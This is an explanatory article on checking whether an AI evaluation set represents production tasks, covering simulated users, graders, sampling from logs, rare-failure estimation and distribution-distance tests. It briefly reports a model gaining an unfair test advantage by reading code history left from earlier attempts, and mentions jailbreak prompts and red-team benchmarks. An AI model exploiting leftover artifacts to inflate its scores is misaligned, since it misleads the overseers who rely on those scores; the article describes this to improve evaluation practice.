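# How to validate that an AI evaluation set represents production tasks, and the regress of meta-evaluation

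## What it means for an evaluation set to represent production tasks

An evaluation set is a collection of test tasks, with a way of scoring the answers, that developers use to judge an AI system before a release or between releases. Production is the live use of the system by real users. Developers use evaluation sets because they can run thousands of test tasks after every small change without exposing customers to mistakes. The results are useful only if they carry over to production. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists "false confidence" among the drawbacks of automated tests that do not match real usage.

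*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks, which are evaluation sets shared by a research community, back to the 1960s, when computer buyers ran sample jobs on several machines to decide which to purchase. In the 1980s, speech recognition and machine translation researchers adopted shared tests that stayed close to the practical job. According to the paper, problems began when people started to treat collections such as ImageNet (photographs to label) and GLUE (language exercises) as measures of vision or language understanding in general. Raji and colleagues liken the tasks in such collections to "samples of convenience", because their makers assembled them from whatever was easily available.

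A company that tests one product has a narrower aim, since its evaluation set only has to represent the tasks that product receives. Even so, evaluators rarely check benchmarks against what happens after deployment, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026). The paper gathers 28 examples from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which test results did not match usefulness in practice. In one, a sepsis-warning model widely used in hospitals missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong internal validation. Because the paper collects failures, it shows that evaluation sets are sometimes badly misleading, but not how often.

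### The tasks, the context and the grader

Suppose an online shop uses a large language model (LLM) as a customer support agent, with tools for looking up orders, verifying identities and issuing refunds. To test the agent on a refund request from a frustrated customer, the shop has to write the request (the task), set up the conditions under which the agent will attempt it (the context), and decide what counts as success (the grader). Any one of these can differ from production even if the other two match it.

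Tasks written by staff tend to be tidier than the ones customers send. A test author might write, "I would like a refund for order 4417, which arrived damaged", while a customer writes, "it came broken again", attaches a photograph and then asks about a different parcel. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from the working requirements of seven companies, describes real assignments as loosely worded, with constraints and required expertise left unstated and information scattered across several kinds of document. An evaluation set can also contain realistic tasks in the wrong proportions. A team that bases its tests on the refund policy will write many about refunds, though most customers may only want to know where their parcel is.

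The context includes the agent's instructions, its tools, the data those tools can access, and whoever the agent is talking to. Anthropic advises teams to keep the tested agent roughly the same as the one in production and to start every attempt from a clean environment. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier attempts. Support agents add another difficulty because their context includes a customer, and in tests a second language model often plays the customer.

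An agent's score can depend on whether its users are simulated or real. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated customer in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with 165 airline and retail tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easier to serve. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote a short message in 1.0% of its turns, compared with 29.0%. The people were crowd workers acting out a written role, so they probably still differed from customers with their own money at stake.

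Simulation can underestimate an agent's success rate as well as overestimate it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 of the retail tasks with participants in four countries. Tasks that the agent had never completed in five simulated runs succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants, while tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time. With only three tasks at each level of difficulty, chance may account for part of both gaps. The error also differed between groups of users. Averaged over the levels of difficulty, simulated success rates were off by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluation can therefore have the right tasks but a context that represents one group of users much better than another.

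The remaining part is the grader, which may be a person, a program that inspects the final state of a database, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades the agent's output). Production instead has online outcomes, meaning whatever a company measures on its real users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) also uses a support agent as its example. Its evaluation measures whether a reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy, while its online outcome is whether the problem stays solved for seven days, with no hand-off to a human and no second contact. A reply can pass the evaluation and still fail on the online outcome if it is correct under the policy but confuses the customer, who writes again the next day.

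Zhou and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. The grader in τ-bench is a program that compares the final database with the expected one. The people playing the customer judged 70.6% of the conversations it failed to be successful, and 33% of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their verdicts are not necessarily right, because a customer cannot see the shop's database and may be content with a refund that broke the rules. But the program's score is not a measure of customer satisfaction.

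Mistakes in the test can matter more than any of this. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computations. A researcher then found vague task descriptions, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software.

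### The population behind the sample

Survey statisticians have long distinguished the cases they hold from the cases they care about. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames*, a guideline for survey designers, defines the target population as the set of units about which someone wants information. For the shop, that is every request customers will bring while the agent is in service, including many that nobody has made yet. The sampling frame is the part of that population the team can draw from. It often consists of production logs, the stored records of live use. Engineers call the record of one whole interaction a trace.

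A frame that leaves out part of the target population suffers from undercoverage. The shop's chat logs, for example, omit customers who telephoned instead or gave up before typing. Overcoverage means the frame includes cases outside that population, such as test chats by the shop's own staff. Drawing a larger sample from the same logs fixes neither problem. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain) describes how Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that public benchmarks didn't match its users' work and builds its own set from its engineering team's sessions. Those sessions are real use, but Cursor's customers may work differently from the people who build the product.

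NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the set without differing significantly in the wider universe. But "similar" means similar to the questions in the set, so if the shop's set is mostly refunds, generalized accuracy mostly measures performance on refunds, and its margin of error doesn't account for the delivery questions the team left out.

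### Three meanings of "represents"

People who agree that an evaluation set should represent production may still want different things from it. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find that "representativeness" has never had a single meaning. It has meant typicality, proportionate match, coverage, and the ability to generalize. For evaluation sets, it helps to distinguish three meanings: the set has the same mix of tasks as production, it covers every kind of production task, or its scores lead to the same decisions as live use would.

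An evaluation set has the same mix as production when each kind of task makes up the same share of both. The statistician Anders Kiaer had this ideal in the 1890s, when he promised an "approximate miniature" of the population. Any such match is relative to the features chosen. A set may match the shop's traffic by topic but not by language, length or the customer's mood, and, as Chasalow and Levy point out, nobody can check every possible variable.

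Coverage requires only that every kind of task be present, whatever its share. In a small set, this can conflict with matching the proportions in production. If one request in a hundred reports a hijacked account, a random sample of 50 requests will contain no such report about 60% of the time, and the shop would surely want to test that case. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and adds that turning user-reported failures into tests ensures that the set reflects actual usage. This is true of where the tasks come from but not of their proportions, since a set built from complaints contains few of the requests that went well.

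The last meaning concerns how a team uses the score. An evaluation set represents production in this sense if the version that wins on the set would also win among users. Teams usually check this against an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to two versions of a system and compares their outcomes. The set does not strictly need to resemble production. If simulated customers raise every version's score by 14 points, the winner stays the same. They distort the comparison when they raise one version's score more than another's. This might happen with an agent that is poor at asking for a missing order number, if it never has to ask a simulated customer for one.

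A small calculation shows how the three meanings differ. Model A solves 95% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, while Model B solves 85% and 60%. The shop's evaluation set contains equal numbers of routine and hard tasks, but 80% of production tasks are routine.

| Mix of tasks | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set: 50% routine, 50% hard | 67.5% | 72.5% | B |
| Production: 80% routine, 20% hard | 84% | 80% | A |

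The ranking flips because the mix of tasks changes, even though each task, context and grade is sound. A leads by 10 points on routine tasks and trails by 20 on hard ones, so A scores higher overall whenever routine tasks make up more than two-thirds of the total. Such reversals also occur with real models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares model rankings under different ways of choosing the questions, which change the mix of subjects. In English, 53.3% of the comparisons showed a significant shift in how a model ranked, and changing the mix could reverse the order of two models even when the overall ranking stayed largely the same.

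The 50/50 set has the wrong mix, but it covers both kinds of task, so this is easy to fix. If the shop knows the production shares, it can multiply each model's routine score by 0.8 and its hard score by 0.2, then add the two. This gives 84% and 80%, with A ahead. Survey statisticians have worked this way since the 1930s, when Jerzy Neyman helped establish the practice of giving some units a better chance of selection than others, then weighting the results by those known chances. One reason to prefer the 50/50 set is that a 50-task set with the production mix would have only ten hard tasks, so one lucky answer would move the hard score by ten points.

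An evaluation set that matches the production mix can still lead to the wrong decision. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), a comparison of programs that choose which model should handle a request, notes that a weighted average treats every success as equally valuable. Suppose a failed hard task costs the shop three times as much as a failed routine one, because the customer cancels the account. Per hundred requests, A fails on 4 routine and 12 hard tasks, which costs 40 units, and B fails on 12 routine and 8 hard tasks, which costs 36. B is then the better choice, even though A fails less often on the same mix.

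### The regress of meta-evaluation

The shop can try to validate its evaluation set by comparing the results with, for example, human raters' verdicts, another benchmark or the seven-day resolution rate. This is meta-evaluation, the evaluation of an evaluation. But the raters may misread the policy, the other benchmark may have faults, and the resolution rate counts a customer who gave up as a success. Agreement among several checks helps but isn't decisive. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) observes that indicators may agree because they share the same institutional bias. Whatever the shop uses to validate its evaluation seems to need validation too, and this is the regress of meta-evaluation.

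There are four competing views of what should count as validation. The first is that the team should sample tasks from production logs, which is the best way to check that they are the tasks users really bring. The second is that scores should predict live outcomes, so that the team can tell whether a change that improves the score will also improve the product. The third is that the evaluation should be compared with other evaluations, to see whether a result reflects an ability of the system or a quirk of one test. The fourth is that scores should agree with human judges, which most directly tests whether the grader gives the same marks as competent people would.

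## The case for sampling from production logs

Suppose the online shop draws 400 conversations at random from last month's logs and finds that the agent failed in 40 of them. The shop can then estimate a failure rate of 10% for the whole month, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. To do this, it only needs to know each conversation's chance of selection, not what customers ask for. A sample drawn with known chances of selection is called a probability sample.

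A random sample matches production on every feature of the tasks, including those nobody thought to check, up to an error that shrinks as the sample grows. If 7% of the shop's customers write in Polish about a late parcel, about 7% of a large random sample will be such messages, even if nobody at the shop has defined that category. The margin of error hardly depends on the amount of traffic. A sample of 400 has the same 3-point margin whether the shop handles 50,000 conversations a month or 50 million.

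The evidence that the set matches production is therefore the way the team drew it, which an outsider can check. This helps with the regress of meta-evaluation, because a random draw needs only a complete list of conversations and a source of random numbers. But it supports only the claim that the tasks are representative. It doesn't show that the grader is right or that the agent will treat a logged task as it would a live one. The sample also represents only the month it came from, and the next month may be different.

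### Drawing the sample

Most of the difficulty is in getting a complete list. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure in unusual detail. The study examined how people use OpenAI's chatbot and didn't test a model, but a team building an evaluation set faces the same choices.

They first defined the population as messages sent to ChatGPT on its consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, which leaves out business, enterprise and education accounts. They then reported that the sample excludes users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. It also excludes people who used ChatGPT without logging in, because the dataset held their messages only from March 2025.

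These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary use, but they could skew a safety evaluation. Banned accounts probably include many of the people who tried to misuse the product, and users may be more likely to delete conversations about sensitive matters. A team can still estimate how much the missing data might matter. If a tenth of the shop's traffic is missing from the logs and the agent fails 3% of the rest, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%.

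The next choice is the unit to sample, which may be a single turn, a conversation or a user. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations with equal probability, then drew one message from each so that long conversations did not dominate. They also drew two samples from a group of about 130,000 users. One represented users in proportion to how many messages they sent, and the other included at most six messages from each user.

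Sampling turns instead of conversations can change the result a great deal. If 90 of 100 support conversations have two turns and 10 have thirty, the long ones make up 10% of the conversations but 62.5% of the turns. An agent that tends to lose track in long conversations will then look much worse on a sample of turns than on a sample of conversations. Several turns from one conversation also give less information than the same number from different conversations, because they tend to succeed or fail together. For a support agent, the conversation is probably the natural unit, because customers care more about whether the problem gets solved than about which turn solves it.

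The conversations have to be drawn at random, which rules out taking the most recent 400 or everything from a quiet Monday. Teams should also check whether their logs are already a sample of traffic. Chatterji and colleagues drew from a table that held only some of the traffic, sampled at a rate that varied over time, so they had to adjust their weights to keep each period in proportion.

Removing private data after sampling can affect the results. In the ChatGPT study, an internal tool stripped personal information from the messages before language models classified them, and no researcher read the text. This probably has little effect on classification by topic, but it may affect grading more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes an apparent rise in fabricated facts on a sample of de-identified conversations. OpenAI suspects that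 its de-identification process produced some false alarms and may have affected GPT-5.5 and its predecessor differently. In the shop's case, a false alarm could occur if a model answers a message whose order number has been blanked out and the grader can't find the reply's order number in the request.

Finally, the team should record the sampling rule alongside the data. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, runs a daily system that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Each run stores the sampled items, their sampling weights, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model used to label them (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). With these records, the company can use one sample to estimate rates by country or by part of the site, and an auditor can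 recompute any published number. Without the weights, a team cannot turn an uneven sample into an estimate for all traffic.

### Uniform, stratified and targeted samples

Uniform sampling gives every trace the same chance of selection. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. Targeted sampling selects traces because something about them suggests a failure.

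Targeted sampling is popular because it finds problems quickly. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, compare several methods and give the weakness of each. Sampling traces with negative feedback finds failures that users reported but misses those they didn't. A classifier that flags likely failures favours the kinds it already detects. Very long or slow traces may be fine, and grouping traces by similarity depends on the features used to group them. They suggest exploring widely at first and relying more on these signals later, but keeping some random traces in every batch so that reviewers may still find failures that no current signal detects.

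For this sort of exploration, *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. A person should read the first 30 or so without suggestions from an AI agent, whose early guesses could bias the reader. Because the 100 traces are meant to cover different users and workflows, the share of failures among them is not an estimate of the production failure rate.

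A stratified sample can serve both purposes if the team weights each stratum's failure rate by its share of traffic and adds the results. Suppose 95% of the shop's traffic is routine and 5% concerns disputed charges. The team draws 200 traces from each stratum and finds 4 failures among the routine ones and 40 among the disputes. The raw failure rate is 44 out of 400, or 11%. The weighted rate is

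0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%.

The team calculates the standard error by multiplying the square of each stratum's share by p(1 − p)/n, adding the results and taking the square root. Here p is the stratum's failure rate and n is its number of traces. The standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0% to 4.8%. The interval is approximate because there were only four routine failures, but it clearly excludes the raw figure of 11%.

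The equal split isn't the best way to estimate the overall rate. If the true failure rates are 2% and 20%, different ways of spending the same 400 traces give these standard errors:

| Sample | Routine / disputes | Error of overall rate | Error of dispute rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 380 / 20 | 0.84 points | about 8.9 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to traffic | 380 / 20 | 0.82 points | 8.9 points |
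| Stratified, for the smallest overall error | 348 / 52 | 0.77 points | 5.5 points |
| Stratified, equal split | 200 / 200 | 0.95 points | 2.8 points |

A uniform sample estimates the overall rate slightly better than the equal split does, and stratifying improves that estimate only a little at best. The equal split is more useful when the shop wants to know about disputes in particular, where it cuts the error by two-thirds. The same reasoning applies when human review is the expensive part. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), stratifying saves the most reviews when an LLM judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others, because people can concentrate on the cases where the judge is unreliable.

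The weights have to be right. If disputes were really 10% of traffic, the estimate would be 3.8% instead of 2.9%. A crude keyword filter is enough for sorting the logs into strata, provided the team applies it to all the logs to get the shares and then samples at random from both the logs it flags and the logs it doesn't. Disputes that the filter misses will appear in the "routine" sample and count at their proper weight.

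### Rare failures

The obvious objection to a proportional sample is that it wastes effort. The shop would spend most of its grading budget on parcel-tracking questions, which the agent handles well, and might never see the failure that leads to a lawsuit.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random traces contain no failures is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n random traces with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 traces with no failures, that limit is about 1%.

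Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and stresses that the absence of an event doesn't mean there is no risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. This matters for AI graders too, because if the shop's grader notices only half of all failures, 300 traces with none reported imply a failure rate below about 2%, not 1%.

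A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 0.4% chance of appearing in a random set of 400. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the shop would need about 300,000 random conversations without a single failure. If it handles a million conversations a month, the failure happens about ten times, but a perfect score on 400 traces is compatible with as many as 7,500 failures. For failures this rare, the objection is correct about uniform sampling.

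The usual reply is to oversample risky cases and then reweight. Pinterest does this on a large scale. Its system adds a small constant to each item's risk score from an existing safety model, then multiplies the sum by the item's views to get a sampling weight. The estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection, so the risk score affects which items the system examines without biasing the estimated rate. In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations per labelled item as when they sampled by views alone.

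The small constant is important because it gives every listed item some chance of selection, even one with a risk score near zero. Reweighting cannot make up for items that had no chance. Unlike oversampling, searching the logs for the word "lawyer" gives conversations without that word no chance of selection. The search may find excellent test cases, but if the team draws nothing from the other conversations, it learns nothing about how often the agent fails in them.

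A poor risk score mainly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the score progressively worse at separating violations from other content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval widened by 27% and then by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score widens the interval more. Using the score unchanged to guide sampling narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unchanged score. With such steep weighting, the few violations with low scores are very unlikely to be sampled, and each one that is sampled gets a very large weight. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which applies unequal sampling to models that write code, addresses this instability by dividing the weighted failures by the sum of the sampled weights.

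Measuring rare failures also requires a very accurate grader. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 views are violations and the grader wrongly flags one non-violating view in a thousand. It will produce about 100 false positives, and the measured rate will be nearly double the real one. If the team knows the grader's false positive rate f and the share r of true violations it catches, it can correct the estimate to (measured rate − f) / (r − f). Pinterest applies this correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and estimates both numbers by sending a random part of the sample to human reviewers. The estimate then depends on the human reviewers as much as on the sampling, so the claim that a random draw needs no further validation is much weaker for rare failures than for common ones.

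Most teams also can't produce the 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day that Pinterest budgets for each policy area. An alternative is to make the model fail more often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples answers from an altered version of the model, then reweights them by the probabilities that the original and altered versions assign to them to estimate the original failure rate. Reweighting worked well on short expressions, where failures take a single form. On longer pieces of code, its estimates were sometimes far off because failures took several forms and the altered model didn't always reproduce them.

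For the most serious failures, a team may care more about whether the system can cope at all than about the exact failure rate. It can then keep a separate stress set of hard cases, as long as nobody reads its score as a production rate. OpenAI publishes both kinds of result for GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult conversations, built around cases that earlier models handled badly, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment, meaning that 17.8% of its outputs broke the policy. On a sample broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be marked as potentially breaking it. Reading the stress result as a production rate would therefore give a figure about 300 times too high. The lower figure is also uncertain because it comes from replaying old conversations with the new model, a method The Decoder describes in its report on OpenAI's Deployment Simulation.

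OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning that error rates on the stress set don't represent average traffic. It also shows how such sets can mislead when used to compare models. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, older models refused less often than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says this is expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. A new model can look better on such a set partly because the cases weren't chosen to defeat it. A random sample of production tasks doesn't have this bias, so it is worth keeping even when it contains few interesting failures.

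### Smaller sets and missing logs

Some teams have a large evaluation set that is impractical to run after every change. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an analytics agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study collected 574 past runs over 52 days, used the first 287 to choose smaller sets of questions, and tested those sets on the 287 later runs.

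Their preferred method stratifies by difficulty. It fits a Rasch model, in which the chance of passing depends only on the difference between the agent's ability and the question's difficulty. It then sorts the questions by difficulty, cuts the list into one slice for each question the smaller set will have, and takes the question nearest the middle of each slice. The table shows the average gap between the estimated pass rate and the full benchmark's pass rate, using the version of the method that also predicts results on the questions it skips.

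| Questions run | Difficulty-stratified | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.65 points | 2.94 points |
| 200 | 1.40 points | 1.79 points |
| 300 | 0.99 points | 1.18 points |
| 400 | 0.47 points | 0.69 points |

An adaptive test, which picks each question based on the answers so far, did even better, with an error of 1.03 points at 200 questions. The team still deployed the fixed sets because they were simpler to run and let developers compare results on the same questions across versions. The 200-question set also worked on 299 runs of five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points.

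These reductions are useful, but the study doesn't show that the benchmark represents production. Internal analysts wrote the questions, which contain no user data, and She and Lin measured error against the full set of 519. If the analysts' questions are tidier than those users ask, a 200-question version will be too. The study also didn't test whether the smaller sets lead to the same release decisions. Random selection came within half a point of the stratified method at each of these sizes, so a team without hundreds of past runs loses little by using it.

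A product that hasn't launched has no logs, and a company with logs may be unable to share them. *AlphaEval* instead builds tasks from what companies need. Its researchers spent about a month with each of seven companies, watching how people worked, agreeing on which parts of the job could stand alone as tasks, and establishing the right answers with experts. The conversations uncovered work that a written request would have left out. One clinical data company first said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a structured data format, but the agent turned out to need to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to form fields and check the constraints. For a recruitment task, the researchers took the correct answers from the company's actual interview decisions.

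This produces realistic tasks but not a probability sample. The researchers chose companies partly for their willingness to share data, and nobody knows what share of all such work the 94 tasks represent. The best agent scored 64.41 out of 100, with a reported margin of 1.83 points across three runs. That margin reflects how much the agent's results vary when it repeats the same tasks, not how much the score would change with seven different companies.

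The overall score also weights six occupational fields equally, regardless of how much of a user's work falls in each. The same agent scored 35.91 in human resources and 75.82 in technology research, so a firm that splits its work evenly between those two should expect about 55.9. Once its product has users, a team that starts with tasks like these can replace the equal weights with each field's share of actual requests.

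## Measuring how closely an evaluation set matches production traffic

Many teams have an evaluation set that isn't a random sample of production traffic, such as one their staff wrote before launch. To measure how far it departs from production, they can compare it with a random sample of live requests. They can sort both sets into the same categories and compare the shares, convert the texts into vectors and measure the distance between the two sets, or train a classifier to predict which set a task came from. These methods compare only the tasks, so the context and the grader need separate checks.

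### Comparing the shares of each category

Suppose the shop sorts its evaluation set and a large sample of live requests into four categories:

| Category | Production | Evaluation set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Parcel tracking | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Account problems | 25% | 0% | 25 points |
| Disputed charges | 15% | 0% | 15 points |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.5. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sources have no category in common. The sum is halved because it counts each mismatch twice, once as a surplus in one category and once as a shortfall in another. A distance of 0.5 means the shop would have to replace half of its test tasks with tasks from other categories to match production.

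The total variation distance also limits how wrong an average score can be, as long as tasks within each category are equally hard in the evaluation set and in production. Let q be a category's share of the set, p its share of production and s the agent's success rate in it. The average score on the set then differs from the average in production by the sum of (q − p) × s over all categories. The positive values of q − p add up to the distance, and the negative ones add up to minus the same amount. Because s is always between 0 and 1, the averages can't differ by more than the distance.

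The worst case for the shop is an agent that solves every refund request and nothing else. It scores 80% on the set and 30% in production. A more plausible agent might solve 90% of refund requests, 95% of tracking questions, 70% of account problems and 40% of disputes, which would give it 91% on the set and 79% in production.

If live tasks are harder than test tasks in the same category, the limit no longer holds. The shop could correct its category shares to bring the distance down to 0, but its test refund requests might still be tidier than real ones. If the agent solves 95% of the tidy requests and 70% of the real ones, the refund score is 25 points too high. In general, the error is at most the total variation distance plus the average gap within categories, weighted by production shares. The shop can't estimate that gap from category labels, so it has to grade some live tasks from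 each category.

The limit is also too loose to help with rare failures. A distance of 0.02 allows an error of 2 percentage points. That hardly matters for a success rate of 80%, but it is about 36 times the 0.056% rate of potential policy violations that OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.5.

Even a random sample will be some distance from production by chance. With the production shares above, 50 random tasks will be about 0.10 away on average, and 400 will be about 0.03 away. If production had 50 equally common categories, 400 random tasks would be about 0.14 away on average. Teams should compare their result with the distance they would get from a random sample of the same size. They should also distrust a small distance measured over only a few categories, because merging categories can lower the distance but never raise it.

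Some researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It averages the two sets of shares and measures how far each lies from that average. With base-2 logarithms it also runs from 0 to 1, but the numbers aren't interchangeable. On this measure, the shop's set is 0.29 from production. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from developers' sessions with an agent, uses it to compare the benchmark with recent live sessions.

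*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) applied the same measure to compare 4,782 sessions from users of JetBrains programming tools with SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents resolve issues in real software projects. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks but well under half of users' messages. In the rest, users asked the agent to explain code, plan, review or run something. The researchers then rewrote the benchmark to resemble real sessions more closely, and scored the match from 0 to 100 on session length, task types and the order of those types.

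Splitting each task into three messages gave a match of 59.6, and adding questions about the code raised it to 77.8. Splitting also roughly doubled the cost of running the agents. But the share of issues they resolved didn't change consistently across four models, so a closer match doesn't necessarily change an evaluation's conclusion.

The match also depends on which sessions the evaluation set is meant to represent. Slinko and colleagues targeted sessions with at least three messages, which make up a third of their sample. The original one-message tasks score 0 against that target, although 50.9% of all the sessions contain only one message.

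### Checking the labels

Few teams can label thousands of requests by hand, so a language model usually does it. Slinko and colleagues had three models label the same 100 sessions, and any two of them agreed on 76.1% of labels on average. The researchers reviewed samples by hand while writing the label definitions but had no human-labelled set to measure accuracy against. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

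Labelling errors that affect both sources equally tend to make the difference between them look smaller. If the shop's labeller correctly decides whether a request is about a refund 90% of the time, true shares of 80% and 30% will appear as 74% and 34%, which shrinks the gap from 50 points to 40. A false difference can appear when errors affect one source more than the other. Suppose refunds make up 30% of both sources, but live requests are messier and the labeller misses three in ten of the refund requests among them. Production will then appear to have only 21%.

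The shop can check for this by having people label a random sample of each source, without knowing which source they are reading, and then calculating the labeller's error rate separately for test tasks and live requests. This takes some human time, and the category comparison then depends on those people's judgement too.

### Comparing the texts with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings doesn't require a list of categories, so it can detect differences that nobody thought to name. The result is harder to interpret, because a distance between two sets of embeddings doesn't translate into a share of tasks or a limit on the error.

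Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used this approach to compare two red-team benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Red-team benchmarks contain prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A method that compares the distinctive words in each text gave an average similarity of about 0.18 among benchmark prompts and about 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Neural embeddings, which compare meaning, gave nearly the same result, at 0.19 and 0.055.

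The benchmark prompts are more like one another than like ordinary queries. But a similarity of 0.057 is hard to judge without a baseline, because people ask chatbots about so many things that two random batches of ordinary queries might not resemble each other much either. A team should therefore measure the similarity between two halves of its production sample before comparing either half with its evaluation set.

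*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) includes a random baseline of this kind. It compares batches of 1,000 real prompts using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that gets closer to 0 as two batches become less alike. The average was 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different places, though all the prompts were in English. A team that validates its evaluation set against requests from one country may therefore learn little about how well the set matches requests from another.

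Simulated customers can raise the right topics in an unrealistic way, so comparing topics isn't enough. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) uses a language model to describe each user's behaviour, then compares embeddings of the descriptions. It also pairs each real conversation with one in which a different user had a similar goal, to show how much real users differ from each other even then.

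Kaur warns against drawing strong conclusions from the gap between red-team prompts and ordinary queries, because production traffic also includes deliberate attacks. An attack benchmark may be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing this would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public. The study therefore shows that these benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but not whether they represent real attacks.

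The gap still matters when a company reports that a model produced no harmful answers on such a benchmark. Kaur points out that a clean result on one kind of prompt puts no upper limit on the harm rate for another unless something links the two. The harmful answers might all come from requests that are rare in the test and common in production. The rule of three likewise applies only to the population that supplied the traces.

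### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A classifier two-sample test checks whether a program can tell test tasks from production tasks. If it can't, the two sources are probably similar in the ways the program can detect. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the underlying idea to the 1950s and 1960s. Friedman's *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* (2003) proposed using modern machine-learning classifiers for it, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) worked out the properties of a simple version.

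To run their version, the shop takes equal numbers of test tasks and live requests, say 200 of each, and labels each one with its source. It shuffles all 400, trains a classifier on half of them to predict the source, and measures the classifier's accuracy on the other 200. If the test tasks and live requests come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of √(1/(4 × 200)), or 3.5 points, and would exceed about 56% only 5% of the time.

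With equal numbers of tasks from each source, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + d) / 2, where d is the total variation distance. A classifier that uses only the four categories in the shop's table does best by labeling every refund request "evaluation set" and everything else "production". It labels 80% of the test tasks and 70% of the live ones correctly, which averages 75%, or (1 + 0.5) / 2. A real classifier may miss some differences, so an accuracy of 75% on a large held-out sample indicates a distance of at least about 0.5.

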